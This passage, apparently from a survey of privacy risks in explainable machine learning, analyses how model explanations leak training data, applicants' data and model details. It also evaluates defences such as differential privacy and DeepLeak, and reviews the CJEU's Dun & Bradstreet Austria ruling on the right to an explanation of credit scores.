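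Duddu and Boutet argue that their attack does more than use correlations the attacker could find in the auxiliary data. They say the model must have memorised private information, because race and sex have an average correlation of about zero with the other features. But the average can be zero even when there is a strong proxy, because positive and negative correlations cancel. For example, if the lender codes the two postcodes as separate yes-or-no columns, their correlations with being white are +0.6 and −0.6. Duddu and Boutet also report a spread of about 0.02 around the average. This would rule out strong proxies if it is the spread of the individual correlations, but not if it is the uncertainty of the average.

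Duddu and Boutet report a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income in the Adult dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.22 that Allana and colleagues report for the same data.

The inequality does not apply when the model uses race or sex as an input, because the explanation then depends on the attribute directly. An attacker who knows everything about the applicant except sex can learn it from the +5 or −5. The inequality also gives no reassurance when a thief has the explanation but not the postcode. The leak through proxies matters in that case, and it should be compared with what the applicant's prediction reveals. On these four datasets, the prediction was nearly as informative as the explanation.

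### Rebuilding a face from a heat map

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, consider a service that recognises emotions in photographs of faces, for instance to monitor students or drowsy drivers. An attacker has the prediction for one photograph and a heat map of the regions that influenced it, but not the photograph, and wants to reconstruct the face and identify the person. The attacker sends other photographs to the service, trains a network to reconstruct each photograph from its prediction and heat map, and then applies the network to the victim's prediction and heat map. Luo and colleagues later used the same method on Shapley values.

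If R is the reconstruction network, y(x) the prediction for photograph x and E(x) the heat map, training minimises

Σ ‖R(y(x), E(x)) − x‖²

which is the total squared error over all pixels.

The prediction consists of six numbers, one per emotion. Two people who look equally happy can get almost the same six numbers, and reconstructions from predictions alone looked similar for different people. In these experiments, a Grad-CAM heat map has 256 scores (16 × 16), each for a particular part of the photograph, so it can show where the eyes, mouth and edges of the face are.

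The reconstruction network has to preserve that layout. Zhao and colleagues first turned the map into a list of 256 numbers, which forces the network to learn which scores belong next to each other. They then tried a convolutional network that summarises the map in 64 numbers, but this loses much of the information about where each score was. A third design, called U-Net, makes the same summary but also copies its intermediate results to the layers that draw the image. For example, the 8 × 8 results go to the layer that draws the face at 8 × 8. The network then enlarges the result to 128 × 128 pixels.

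Each design did better than the one before, and combining U-Net with the plain list did best. Even the plain list did much better than the prediction alone.

The attack used three main datasets:

| Dataset | Images | What the target predicts | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCV-MEFED | 24,120 photographs of 115 people | Emotion or identity | 128 × 128 |
| CelebA | 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities | Identity | 256 × 256 |
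| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits | Digit | 32 × 32 |

The researchers trained the target on half of each dataset and gave the attacker the other half, keeping a fifth of that for testing. To measure how well the attack identified people, they trained a separate face-recognition network on real photographs and ran it on the reconstructions. When the attack used one heat map as well as the predictions, the network recognised up to 33 times as many faces from the emotion service as when the attack used predictions alone. On CelebA, it recognised 2.4 times as many.

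The 33-fold figure is large partly because a predicted emotion reveals little about identity. With 115 people, a random guess is right 0.9% of the time. If reconstructions from predictions alone did no better than that, a 33-fold improvement would mean recognising 29% of faces. On CelebA, the prediction is a list of scores for 1,000 people, so the attacker probably knows who the person is before reconstructing anything, and the heat map only improves the picture.

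The attacker's half of CelebA must have contained other photographs of the celebrities the target model was trained on, because the model could identify only those people. A real attacker might not have such photographs, so Zhao and colleagues also trained the attack on FaceScrub, a different collection of faces. The attack still did better with explanations than with predictions alone, but not as well as when it was trained on CelebA.

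Zhao and colleagues used small target networks, with only a few convolutional layers, because deeper networks would have produced Grad-CAM maps with fewer than 16 × 16 scores. A service that uses a modern deep network might therefore leak less through Grad-CAM than these results suggest. The target's accuracy made no difference to the attack. Maps that focused on the face rather than the background gave better reconstructions, so a better explanation can also reveal more private information.

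The amount of leakage also depended on the type of map. Plain gradients leaked less than Grad-CAM, and the map that leaked the most multiplied each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Such a map contains the photograph in distorted form, just as integrated gradients and Shapley values contain an applicant's data.

Only one of the 25 studies in Oksuz and colleagues' 2026 review, by Zhao and colleagues, reconstructs images from explanations, so this evidence comes from one group's experiments.

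### One heat map for each emotion

A user might ask why the service chose "happy" and also why it did not choose "angry". Grad-CAM can answer with a separate map for each emotion. It builds them all from the same ingredients, the responses A₁, A₂ and so on of the filters in the target's last convolutional layer. The map for class c is

E_c = ReLU(Σ α_{c,k} A_k)

where α_{c,k} is the weight of filter k for that class. Because of the ReLU, each map hides whatever counted against its class.

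Suppose two filters respond to one spot on a face with values of 3 and 2. If the weights for "happy" are 1 and 1, the happy map has a value of 5 there, but many other pairs of responses would also give 5. If the weights for "angry" are 1 and −1, the angry map has a value of 1. Someone who knows the weights can use the two maps to solve for both responses. The reconstruction network isn't given the weights, but it can learn to combine the maps in a similar way.

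Zhao and colleagues gave the network all six maps stacked together, which raised the maximum improvement over predictions alone from 33-fold to 39-fold. Releasing the response of every filter separately, which developers may want for debugging, raised it to 42-fold. Since the recognition rate can't exceed 100%, predictions alone had revealed at most 2.4% of the identities in that case.

Most of the gain came from the first heat map, so returning additional maps for each photograph would increase the risk further, but by much less than returning the first.

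### When the attacker makes the heat map

Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return no explanations. Without the photograph, the thief can't calculate its heat map directly and has to guess it instead:

1. Train a substitute for the target on the attacker's own photographs, and make a heat map for each photograph from the substitute.
2. Train a second network to guess that heat map from the real target's prediction.
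3. Train the reconstruction network on the predictions and the guessed maps.
4. Take the victim's prediction, guess the heat map, and enter both into the reconstruction network.

This method recognised up to 2.15 times as many faces as the ordinary attack on predictions. Its results came close to those with real heat maps but never matched them.

The attacker calculates the guessed map entirely from the prediction, so the map can't contain new information about the victim. The improvement must come from better use of the prediction. Learning to draw a heat map first seems to teach the network which parts of a face matter. The ordinary attack on predictions was therefore a weak baseline, and comparing real heat maps with it exaggerates what they reveal. The attack that uses guessed maps is the fairer baseline, and real heat maps still outperform it, but by less.

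Attackers can derive more accurate explanations when they hold the input. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Yan and colleagues that copies image classifiers. Explanations generated by the attacker gave part of the advantage that the service's own explanations gave. Oksuz and colleagues also describe a membership attack by Ma and colleagues on services that return only a label. This attack uses feature importance to choose which altered copies of a record to send, with a limit of 500 queries. It identifies some members with high confidence, but only among records it first selects as especially vulnerable.

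## Defences and what each one protects

A lender that publishes explanations has three things to protect: the records that trained its model, the data of the applicant whose result it explains, and the model itself. Most defences protect only one of them. Private training, for example, makes it harder to tell whose records trained the model, but someone who steals an applicant's explanation can still work out the applicant's income.

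### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a program releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a program with some randomness in it, such as a training procedure that adds noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

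With a small ε, any result is nearly as likely without a given person's record as with it. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in 100,000 or less.

Differential privacy also limits membership inference. An attacker's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, the true-positive rate is therefore at most 0.1% × e^ε.

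| ε | e^ε | Largest share of members an attacker could find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | almost all |

Developers usually train neural networks privately with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, DP-SGD caps each record's influence on the model's parameters and then adds random noise.

Explanations of a privately trained model keep its differential privacy guarantee if the explainer uses no information about the training data beyond the model itself. For a given applicant and any set S of explanations, let T be the set of models that would produce an explanation in S. The explanation falls in S exactly when the model falls in T, and the differential privacy inequality already covers T. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) apply this property, called post-processing, in *Model Explanations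 with Differential Privacy*. The guarantee holds however many explanations an attacker collects, because the program uses the training data only once.

Many ordinary explainers use data records as well as the model. SHAP averages over background records, LIME calculates quartiles from the training data, and example-based explanations return stored records. If those records come from the training set, information about them reaches the caller through the explanation, and training the model privately doesn't prevent this.

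The same problem affects a defence that *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) proposes against membership attacks that use counterfactuals. The defence combines DP-SGD with active learning, which aims to train on fewer people by starting with a tenth of the available records and repeatedly adding the 50 about which the model is least confident. But the counterfactuals come from NICE, which starts from a real record, so the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover them. Active learning also favours difficult cases, and Oksuz and colleagues note that difficult and unusual records tend to leak more.

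Ezzeddine and colleagues tested the defence on brainwave recordings and Wi-Fi signals, with ε between 1 and 10. On the brainwave data, counterfactuals had raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Oksuz and colleagues report that private training reduced the leak, with some loss of usefulness.

Patel and colleagues measured how much private training can reduce accuracy. They trained neural networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to recognise facial expressions.

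| Training | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| Not private | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| ε = 10 | 81% | 80% |
| ε = 2 | 74% | 62% |
| ε = 0.5 | 52% | 51% |

At ε = 0.5, the review model was barely better than random guessing. The explanations also got worse. All the face models misclassified one photograph as happy. The explanation for the ε = 0.5 model spread importance randomly across the picture, while those for the less private models highlighted the area around the lips.

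### What private training leaves exposed

The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover a new applicant's record, because that record isn't in the training data. Even if the lender had trained its credit model with differential privacy, the applicant's attributions would still be −20 and −80, and a thief could still reverse them.

Private training doesn't prevent copying either. Its guarantee for the people in the training data holds even if an attacker sees the whole model, so the lender could publish the weights 2, −40 and 0 without weakening that guarantee.

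### Private explanations

An explainer often needs real records for comparison, and these may be as sensitive as the training data. Patel and colleagues designed an explainer to protect them. Like LIME, it fits a linear model around the applicant, but it uses m real records instead of made-up ones. If z is the applicant's record and f the hidden model, the explainer looks for the weights φ that minimise

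(1/m) × Σ α(‖x − z‖) × [ φ · (x − z) − f(x) ]²

The sum runs over the reference records x, and α gives less weight to those further from the applicant. The explainer improves φ in small steps and adds random noise to each one. The researchers prove that if

α(d) ≤ c / [2d(d + 1)]

at every distance d, one record can shift a step's gradient by at most c/m. The noise only has to hide a shift of that size.

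The method therefore works best with a lot of data. One of the researchers' datasets has about 1.5 million census records, so with c = 1 each record shifts the gradient by less than a millionth. A lender with 1,000 reference records would need about 1,500 times as much noise for the same ε.

With ε = 0.1 for each explanation, the private method agreed with LIME on 3.9 of the five most influential words in a film review, on average. Reducing ε to 0.01 increased the fitting error, measured against the best linear explanation, about sixfold on reviews and faces and about 22-fold on census records. On faces, the heat maps looked meaningful only when ε was above about 0.07.

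The explainer protects the model's training data much less. If the owner didn't train the model privately, the guarantee for that data weakens in proportion to m, the size of the reference set. Explanations need a large reference set to stay accurate, but a large set makes the guarantee practically meaningless.

### DeepLeak

Ben Hmida and colleagues wanted to avoid the accuracy loss from private training, so they tried to remove signs of training-set membership from the explanations instead. Their system, DeepLeak, covers 15 explanation methods, including gradients, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. It also covers ProtoDash, which returns representative examples, and Anchors, which finds parts of an image that are enough to keep the prediction stable. They tested it on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the GTSRB traffic signs.

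They first built a stronger attack that uses only the explanation. The attacker trains a shadow model and then a classifier that separates members' explanations from non-members'. In the main tests, the shadow model's training images came from the target's own training set, and its non-members came from a different kind of data.

The attack found far more CIFAR-10 members when the non-members were a different kind of image from the members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.95% to 10.38% of members across seven explanation methods, compared with 0.07% to 0.52% when the non-members were the same kind. If the images used to test the attack also differed in kind from the members, some of its success came from recognising the kind of image rather than membership. The attack still found 0.93% to 8.95% of members when the shadow model's training images did not overlap with the target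 model's.

Ben Hmida and colleagues identify three properties that predict leakage. An explanation leaks more if a few features receive most of the score, if some gradients are unusually large, and if small changes to the input change the explanation a lot. They also say leakage correlates strongly with overfitting, but one of their experiments offers little support for this. When they raised the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%, the average share of members found fell only from 11% to 9%, and most of the drop came from one method, Grad-CAM++.

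For the five methods without adjustable settings, DeepLeak changes the finished explanation in three steps:

1. Clip the scores, so that none goes beyond a fixed limit.
2. Mask weak scores by setting them to zero.
3. Add random noise.

Suppose the lender clipped its attributions at 50 points and masked any smaller than 25 in magnitude. Clipping would change −20, −80, 0 to −20, −50, 0, and masking would change that to 0, −50, 0. After adding noise, the lender might publish 4, −47, −3. The applicant would still learn that missed payments mattered most, but not that income lowered the score by 20 points, and the attributions would no longer add up to the 100-point gap.

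For the other ten methods, DeepLeak searches for settings that leak less. SHAP and LIME, for example, can divide an image into fewer, larger regions, which reduces leakage without adding noise to the scores.

Overall, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that hardening cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The table compares some of the individual results with those for DP-SGD, measured as the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

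| Explanation and dataset | Default settings | DeepLeak | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| LIME, GTSRB | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| SHAP, GTSRB | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Integrated gradients, GTSRB | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

The DP-SGD models had ε between 8 and 10, a range where the formal limit on an attacker is almost meaningless. Private training also made them 2.5% to 10% less accurate. Oddly, the attack on Anchors improved after private training, which may be another sign that the attack detects something besides membership.

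The reported loss of usefulness, at most 3.3% on average, is weak evidence that the explanations remain correct. Ben Hmida and colleagues measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a service that sent everyone the same explanation would get a perfect score. They considered measuring faithfulness to the model but decided against it because the values varied too much between methods. The 3.3% also appears to average only the eight combinations of method and dataset in which stability got worse, and the largest loss among them was 8.4%.

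Ben Hmida and colleagues don't report testing DeepLeak against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker could apply the same hardening to the shadow model's explanations and retrain the classifier on them. DeepLeak selects the settings that work best against one attack, so it may hide only the patterns that attack uses. The researchers acknowledge that their defences are empirical and carry no formal guarantee.

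### Noise in a fraud detector's explanations

In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) add noise to SHAP values from a model that three simulated banks train together without pooling their records. An attacker who saw explanations from an ordinary centralised model identified training-set members with 61.67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Joint training reduced this to 51.58%, and adding noise with ε = 1.2 reduced it to 49.75%. Eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten.

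Most of the improvement therefore came from the joint training. The test used 1,200 explanations, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so 51.58% was already indistinguishable from guessing, and the noise could barely improve the protection.

An individual customer's explanation might also be close to useless. The researchers limit each vector of 40 SHAP values to a length of 0.8 and then add noise to every value. By their formula, the noise has an average size of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, per value. The ranking of features may survive because averaging over thousands of explanations cancels much of the noise.

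When Gul and Homayounvala instead added noise to the model's internal values, both the attack and the fraud detector did no better than guessing. They tested only one random draw of noise, and the attacker did not retrain on the noisy explanations.

### MemGuard

*MemGuard* (2019) presents a defence that adds noise to a model's confidence scores. The noise is designed to mislead a classifier that infers which records were in the training data, and it never changes the predicted class. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that the original tests did not consider attackers who adapt to the defence, and reports much higher attack accuracy than earlier estimates.

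Liu and colleagues tested their pixel-blotting attack against MemGuard with explanations from LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. The attack's AUC was still between 0.872 and 0.885, where random guessing would give 0.5. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that protecting the confidence scores leaves the explanations unprotected.

That is true, but it may be only part of the reason for the failure. The attack also tracks the model's confidence over many damaged copies of each image, and on CIFAR-100 it had worked about as well without explanations. MemGuard may therefore also be weak against attackers who compare many predictions.

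### Repeated requests

Adding new noise to every explanation protects little if the attacker can keep asking. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 points to the income attribution of −20. A single explanation might then show −60 or +20. If the noise in each answer is independent, the average of k answers has a standard deviation of

σ/√k

where σ is the standard deviation of one answer. After 100 requests, the noise has fallen tenfold, from 40 points to 4. Each thousand of income is worth 2 points, so the error in an income estimate falls from 20 to 2.

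The lender could calculate the noise from the application and a secret key, so that the same application always gets the same explanation. But an attacker could send applications that differ only in age, which this model ignores. Each would get different noise around the same income attribution, so the attacker could average the noisy attributions to estimate the true one.

This averaging doesn't work on a single stolen report, because the thief doesn't have the victim's record and so can't request its explanation again.

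A privacy budget limits the total privacy loss from repeated explanations. In the simplest calculation, k explanations that each have a privacy loss of ε have a total loss of kε. If the lender allows a total of 1 and each explanation has a loss of 0.01, it can give 100 explanations. More precise calculations give a total that grows roughly with √k when ε is small. To keep that total fixed, the lender must increase the noise in each answer by a factor of about √k, which cancels the attacker's gain from averaging.

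The lender must count everyone's requests against the same budget, because one attacker can use several accounts. Once the budget runs out, applicants get no explanation unless the service can produce one without using the protected records again.

Patel and colleagues designed an explainer that reuses earlier explanations to save its privacy budget. If a new applicant closely resembles an earlier one, it returns the earlier explanation, which uses none of the budget. Otherwise, it starts from the most suitable earlier explanation, which usually shortens the calculation. In tests with batches of 1,500 queries, it used most of its budget on roughly the first 100. After the budget ran out, it could still construct new explanations entirely from old ones, though these were less accurate.

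Explanations for unusual applicants use more of the privacy budget, because fewer earlier explanations fit them. The privacy proof covers the reference records but not the people who request explanations. If the service reuses one customer's explanation for another, the second customer may learn something about the first.

### The explained person's data

To protect the applicant, the lender would need a different guarantee. For any two applicants x and x′ and any explanation e, a private explainer A would have to satisfy

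Pr[A(x) = e] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) = e]

If incomes run from 0 to 200, the attribution of income runs from −100 to +300. Achieving local differential privacy with Laplace noise, a standard method, would then require noise with an average size of 400/ε, which is 400 points at ε = 1. The applicant's true attribution is −20, so this much noise would make the explanation worthless. Luo and colleagues left differential privacy out of their tests because of this difficulty.

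The lender could instead hide only income differences of up to 10. These change the attribution by up to 20 points, so noise with an average size of 20/ε would be enough. Someone with the report couldn't easily tell an income of 40 from one of 50, but could still tell 40 from 150.

Allana and colleagues compare defences against attribute inference that act before, during and after training. Oksuz and colleagues praise them for measuring the attack's success, the faithfulness of the explanations and the model's usefulness together.

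A service can also return coarser explanations. If there are only N possible explanations, each one reveals at most log₂ N bits about the applicant, whatever method the attacker uses. A letter that lists the two most important of 20 features in order has 20 × 19 = 380 possible versions, so it reveals at most 8.6 bits. The rounding that barely weakened Luo and colleagues' main attack can still reveal up to 32.5 bits for 14 features.

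The number of bits an explanation reveals doesn't show how sensitive the information is. A letter that gives "recent bankruptcy" as the main reason for a decision discloses the bankruptcy to anyone who reads it. Coarser explanations are also less useful to the applicant, who may learn that missed payments mattered but not how much.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, change the model instead. They forecast electricity use in homes, where explanations can reveal when people cook or watch television. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total size of the SHAP values, the entropy of an explanation is

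H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is low when a few features dominate and high when the scores are evenly spread. During training, a penalty of λ(α − H)² pushes the entropy towards a target α.

The researchers tested the defence on data from three British houses. The rank correlation between explanations of new and training records fell in all three. In the second house, it fell from 0.72 to 0.58, while the average forecasting error rose from 0.113 to 0.126. In the third, divergence between explanations fell from 0.432 to 0.417, although greater divergence was meant to indicate better privacy. The researchers measured how similar the explanations were, but not how often an attacker correctly identified a record or a habit.

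The method could also make a model worse in ways that forecasting error doesn't measure. The credit model's attributions of −20, −80 and 0 have low entropy partly because the model doesn't use age. Training it to spread the scores more evenly would push it towards using age.

### The model

Small changes to explanations have done little to prevent copying. Adding simple noise to them barely affected the attack by Yan and colleagues that trains a copy on invented images. The copy also learned from the target's predictions, so even removing the explanations might not have stopped the attack. Withholding LIME's bin edges also has a weakness, because attackers can calculate their own.

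Counterfactuals may be easier to protect. Oksuz and colleagues describe earlier work by Ezzeddine and colleagues that built differential privacy into the counterfactual generator. Copies trained with the private counterfactuals agreed with the target model little more often than copies trained without counterfactuals, and the private counterfactuals remained somewhat useful to users. An attacker could still copy the model from its predictions.

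XRand, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, hides which features matter most to a model. It may swap each top feature with one of the next 50, and the swaps that distort the explanations least are the most likely. It then adjusts each customer's SHAP values to match the new ranking. The service does this once and keeps the result, so an attacker can't average the noise away.

The researchers tested XRand on malware detectors that learn partly from files submitted by the public. The attacker uses SHAP values to find features typical of harmless software, then submits files that train the detector to treat those features as signs that a file is safe. When 1% of the training files were poisoned, 77.8% of the attacker's malware got past one detector. With XRand at ε = 1, 10.2% did. By the researchers' measure, the explanations XRand altered identified important features about as well as the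 originals.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only this attack. Their guarantee covers the identity of the top features, not the training records or a customer's data. An attacker with enough predictions could also estimate the features' importance without the service's explanations. XRand misleads auditors as well as attackers. If race were among a lender's top ten features, XRand could move it out of the top ten.

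### Query limits, access control and deletion

A query limit works best against attacks that need many requests, such as copying a deep network. It does little to protect a linear model, which a caller can recover from one gradient, and the attacks on Shapley values worked with 100 queries. Oksuz and colleagues add that an attacker can spread requests over several accounts, and that copying a model with a few counterfactuals can look like normal use. Systems that detect suspicious query patterns face the same problem.

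Query limits can't protect a report that has already left the service. Oksuz and colleagues recommend limiting who can see stored reports and how long companies keep them, encrypting the reports in storage and in transit, and recording who opens them. These are ordinary security measures, and the review proposes them without experimental evidence. But they directly address the theft of reports, which private training does not.

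A service can also give different readers different explanations. An auditor may need exact scores for thousands of applicants, while an applicant may need only the main reasons for one decision. A lender that kept the detailed scores on an internal system would give outside attackers less information, but the auditor's copy would also need protection.

Deletion works only if it covers every copy, including logs, backups and reports sent to contractors. It doesn't remove an explanation a customer has posted online or a simplified model others have downloaded, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing simplified models for leaks before releasing them. A lender that deletes its reports may also find it harder to show later why it refused someone a loan.

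| Defence | Asset it protects | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training (DP-SGD) | Training records | Formal guarantee, but almost no formal limit on membership attacks at ε = 8 or more | New customers' data, copying, explainers that reuse training records |
| Private explanations (Patel and colleagues) | Reference records | Formal guarantee; agreed with LIME on 3.9 of the top 5 words | Training records of a non-private model, the explained person's data, copying |
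| DeepLeak (Ben Hmida and colleagues) | Training records | Leakage down 46.5–95% against a fixed attack | Attackers who retrain, faithfulness of the explanations |
| Noise on SHAP values (Gul and Homayounvala) | Training records | Attack accuracy down from 51.58% to 49.75%, within the margin of error | Attackers who retrain, usefulness of individual explanations |
| *MemGuard* | Training records, through confidence scores | AUC still 0.872–0.885 with explanations | Explanations, attackers who compare many predictions |
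| Coarser explanations | The explained person's data | Fixed limit on the information in one explanation | Sensitive reasons stated openly |
| Entropy regularization (Sharma and colleagues) | Household habits and training records | Explanations less alike on most measures | Success of real attacks, effects on the model |
| Perturbed explanations | The model | Copy's accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points | Copying from predictions |
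| XRand (Nguyen and colleagues) | The ranking of top features | Poisoning success down from 77.8% to 10.2% | Other attacks, accuracy of audits |
| Query limits | The model | Slow down attacks that need many requests | Attacks with few queries, multiple accounts, stolen reports |
| Access control and deletion | The explained person's data | Recommended, without experimental tests | Copies already shared, explanations that attackers derive themselves |

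## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation of a credit score

A lender could prevent many of these attacks by not explaining its decisions, but European Union law often requires it to explain them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over how companies use their data, including a right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. The leading judgment on that right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 27 February 2025.

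### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more than it had already told her. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that D&B had met its obligation, although D&B had told her nothing more since the ruling.

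The information D&B gave CK also appeared to be wrong. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK sued, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- CK's personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
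- the formula that produced the score
- the value D&B gave CK for each factor
- the exact ranges of data that receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

When a score is a sum of points, the values for each factor are close to a list of attributions. The ranges would be the model's real thresholds, unlike LIME's bin edges. With the formula as well, CK or anyone she showed the papers to could rebuild the scoring model, and the list of scores could expose other customers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

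### What the company must explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This provision can bind a credit bureau as well as a lender, because the Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the result.

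In CK's case the Court held that the article gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even when the calculation is complicated, the company must explain these concisely and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of their data it used.

The Court based this largely on the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their view of it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it.

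A company therefore does not satisfy the article by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. The Court also cited official guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. D&B must also explain how it arrived at the actual assessment if that differed from the score it sent her. CK can separately check whether the underlying data are correct through her general right to see her own data.

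### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person who was scored may see. A court can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should not be refused all information.

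Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the balance between access and trade secrecy depends on the case and a member state can't fix the result in advance. It left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

### Which explanation would be enough

The judgment does not mention Shapley values or any other attribution method, so we can only infer how it applies to them. The applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments scored 560, and the lender required 600. The lender could explain this refusal in several ways.

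| Form | What the letter contains | What the applicant learns | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | "Too many missed payments and a low income" | What counted against the application | Two features the model uses |
| Ranked list | Missed payments first, then income | Which of the two mattered more | The order for one applicant |
| Exact attributions | Income −20, missed payments −80, age 0 | How much each feature counted, compared with the baseline person | The weights, given the baseline and the applicant's data |
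| Changed data | "With two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved you" | A change that would have reversed the decision | One point on the other side of the decision boundary |

A letter that gives only the main reasons for a lender's decision probably doesn't satisfy the right to an explanation. It leaves out any data that helped the applicant and doesn't explain how the lender reached its decision. The lender could improve the letter by adding that the score rises with income, falls with each missed payment and ignores age. A ranked list of reasons has the same gaps, and the applicant still wouldn't know how far the score was from a pass.

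Exact attributions contain the most numbers but could also fail the Court's test. The −80 is hard to interpret without knowing that the baseline person had one missed payment. The 0 for age doesn't prove that the model ignores age, so the list doesn't reliably show which data the lender used. Attributions can also mislead people about which change would help them.

The statement about changed data is closest to what the Court suggested. The lender could add that an income of 60 would also have been enough, since 600 + 120 − 120 = 600. These two statements would be more useful to most applicants than the three attributions. A rival who read them could work out that a missed payment lowers the score at least as much as losing 20,000 of income would, and a large collection of such letters would reveal more.

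The lender also chooses which changes to mention. It might tell an applicant about a change in income but not that a different postcode would have reversed the decision. The lender's duty to make clear which data it used should prevent this, so a statement of how different data would have changed the result works best alongside a list of the data used.

A thief who intercepts a lender's letter learns more from a clear explanation than from attributions. The phrase "two missed payments instead of three" reveals that the applicant missed three payments, while the thief would need access to the model to work that out from an attribution of −80. The applicant already knows how many payments they missed, so the lender can reduce the risk by controlling who else sees the letter.

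A letter would probably satisfy the judgment if it listed the data used, showed which way each item pushed the score, and gave one or two changes that would have reversed the result. It would not have to include exact attributions.

### What followed in Austria and Germany

Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial services. It warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, because the explanation must fit the individual case. It said companies could, for example, explain how different data would change the result, and that it could fine those that fail to comply.

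Austria's Federal Administrative Court soon applied the judgment to a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court found that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the data protection authority went beyond requiring explanations and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent.

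On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden in Germany gave the most detailed answer to what a credit bureau must say. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes how the applicant in the case sought a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk" before refusing the loan. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by the applicant.

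The court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score, explain why they help predict repayment, and say how changes to the data would alter the result. It allowed SCHUFA to withhold its formula, its coefficients and its comparison groups. The parties could appeal.

It may be hard to explain how changes would affect a score while keeping the coefficients secret. If the lender in the credit example told the applicant that one fewer missed payment would raise the score from 560 to 600, the lender would reveal the coefficient of 40. It could avoid this by saying only that the decision would change, or by giving a rough range. The same exact statement about a more complex model would reveal much less, because the effect of a missed payment would vary from person to person.

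German civil courts disagree on whether trade secrets protect the weights used in a credit score. One Bavarian judgment published in 2025 held that a credit bureau must explain how, and with what weight, the input data affect the score, and that trade secrets do not override this duty. Another judgment held that trade secrets do protect the parameters and weights.

In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, limited who can claim an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had thought it enough that such scores could determine whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the score led to a specific decision that significantly affected this customer.

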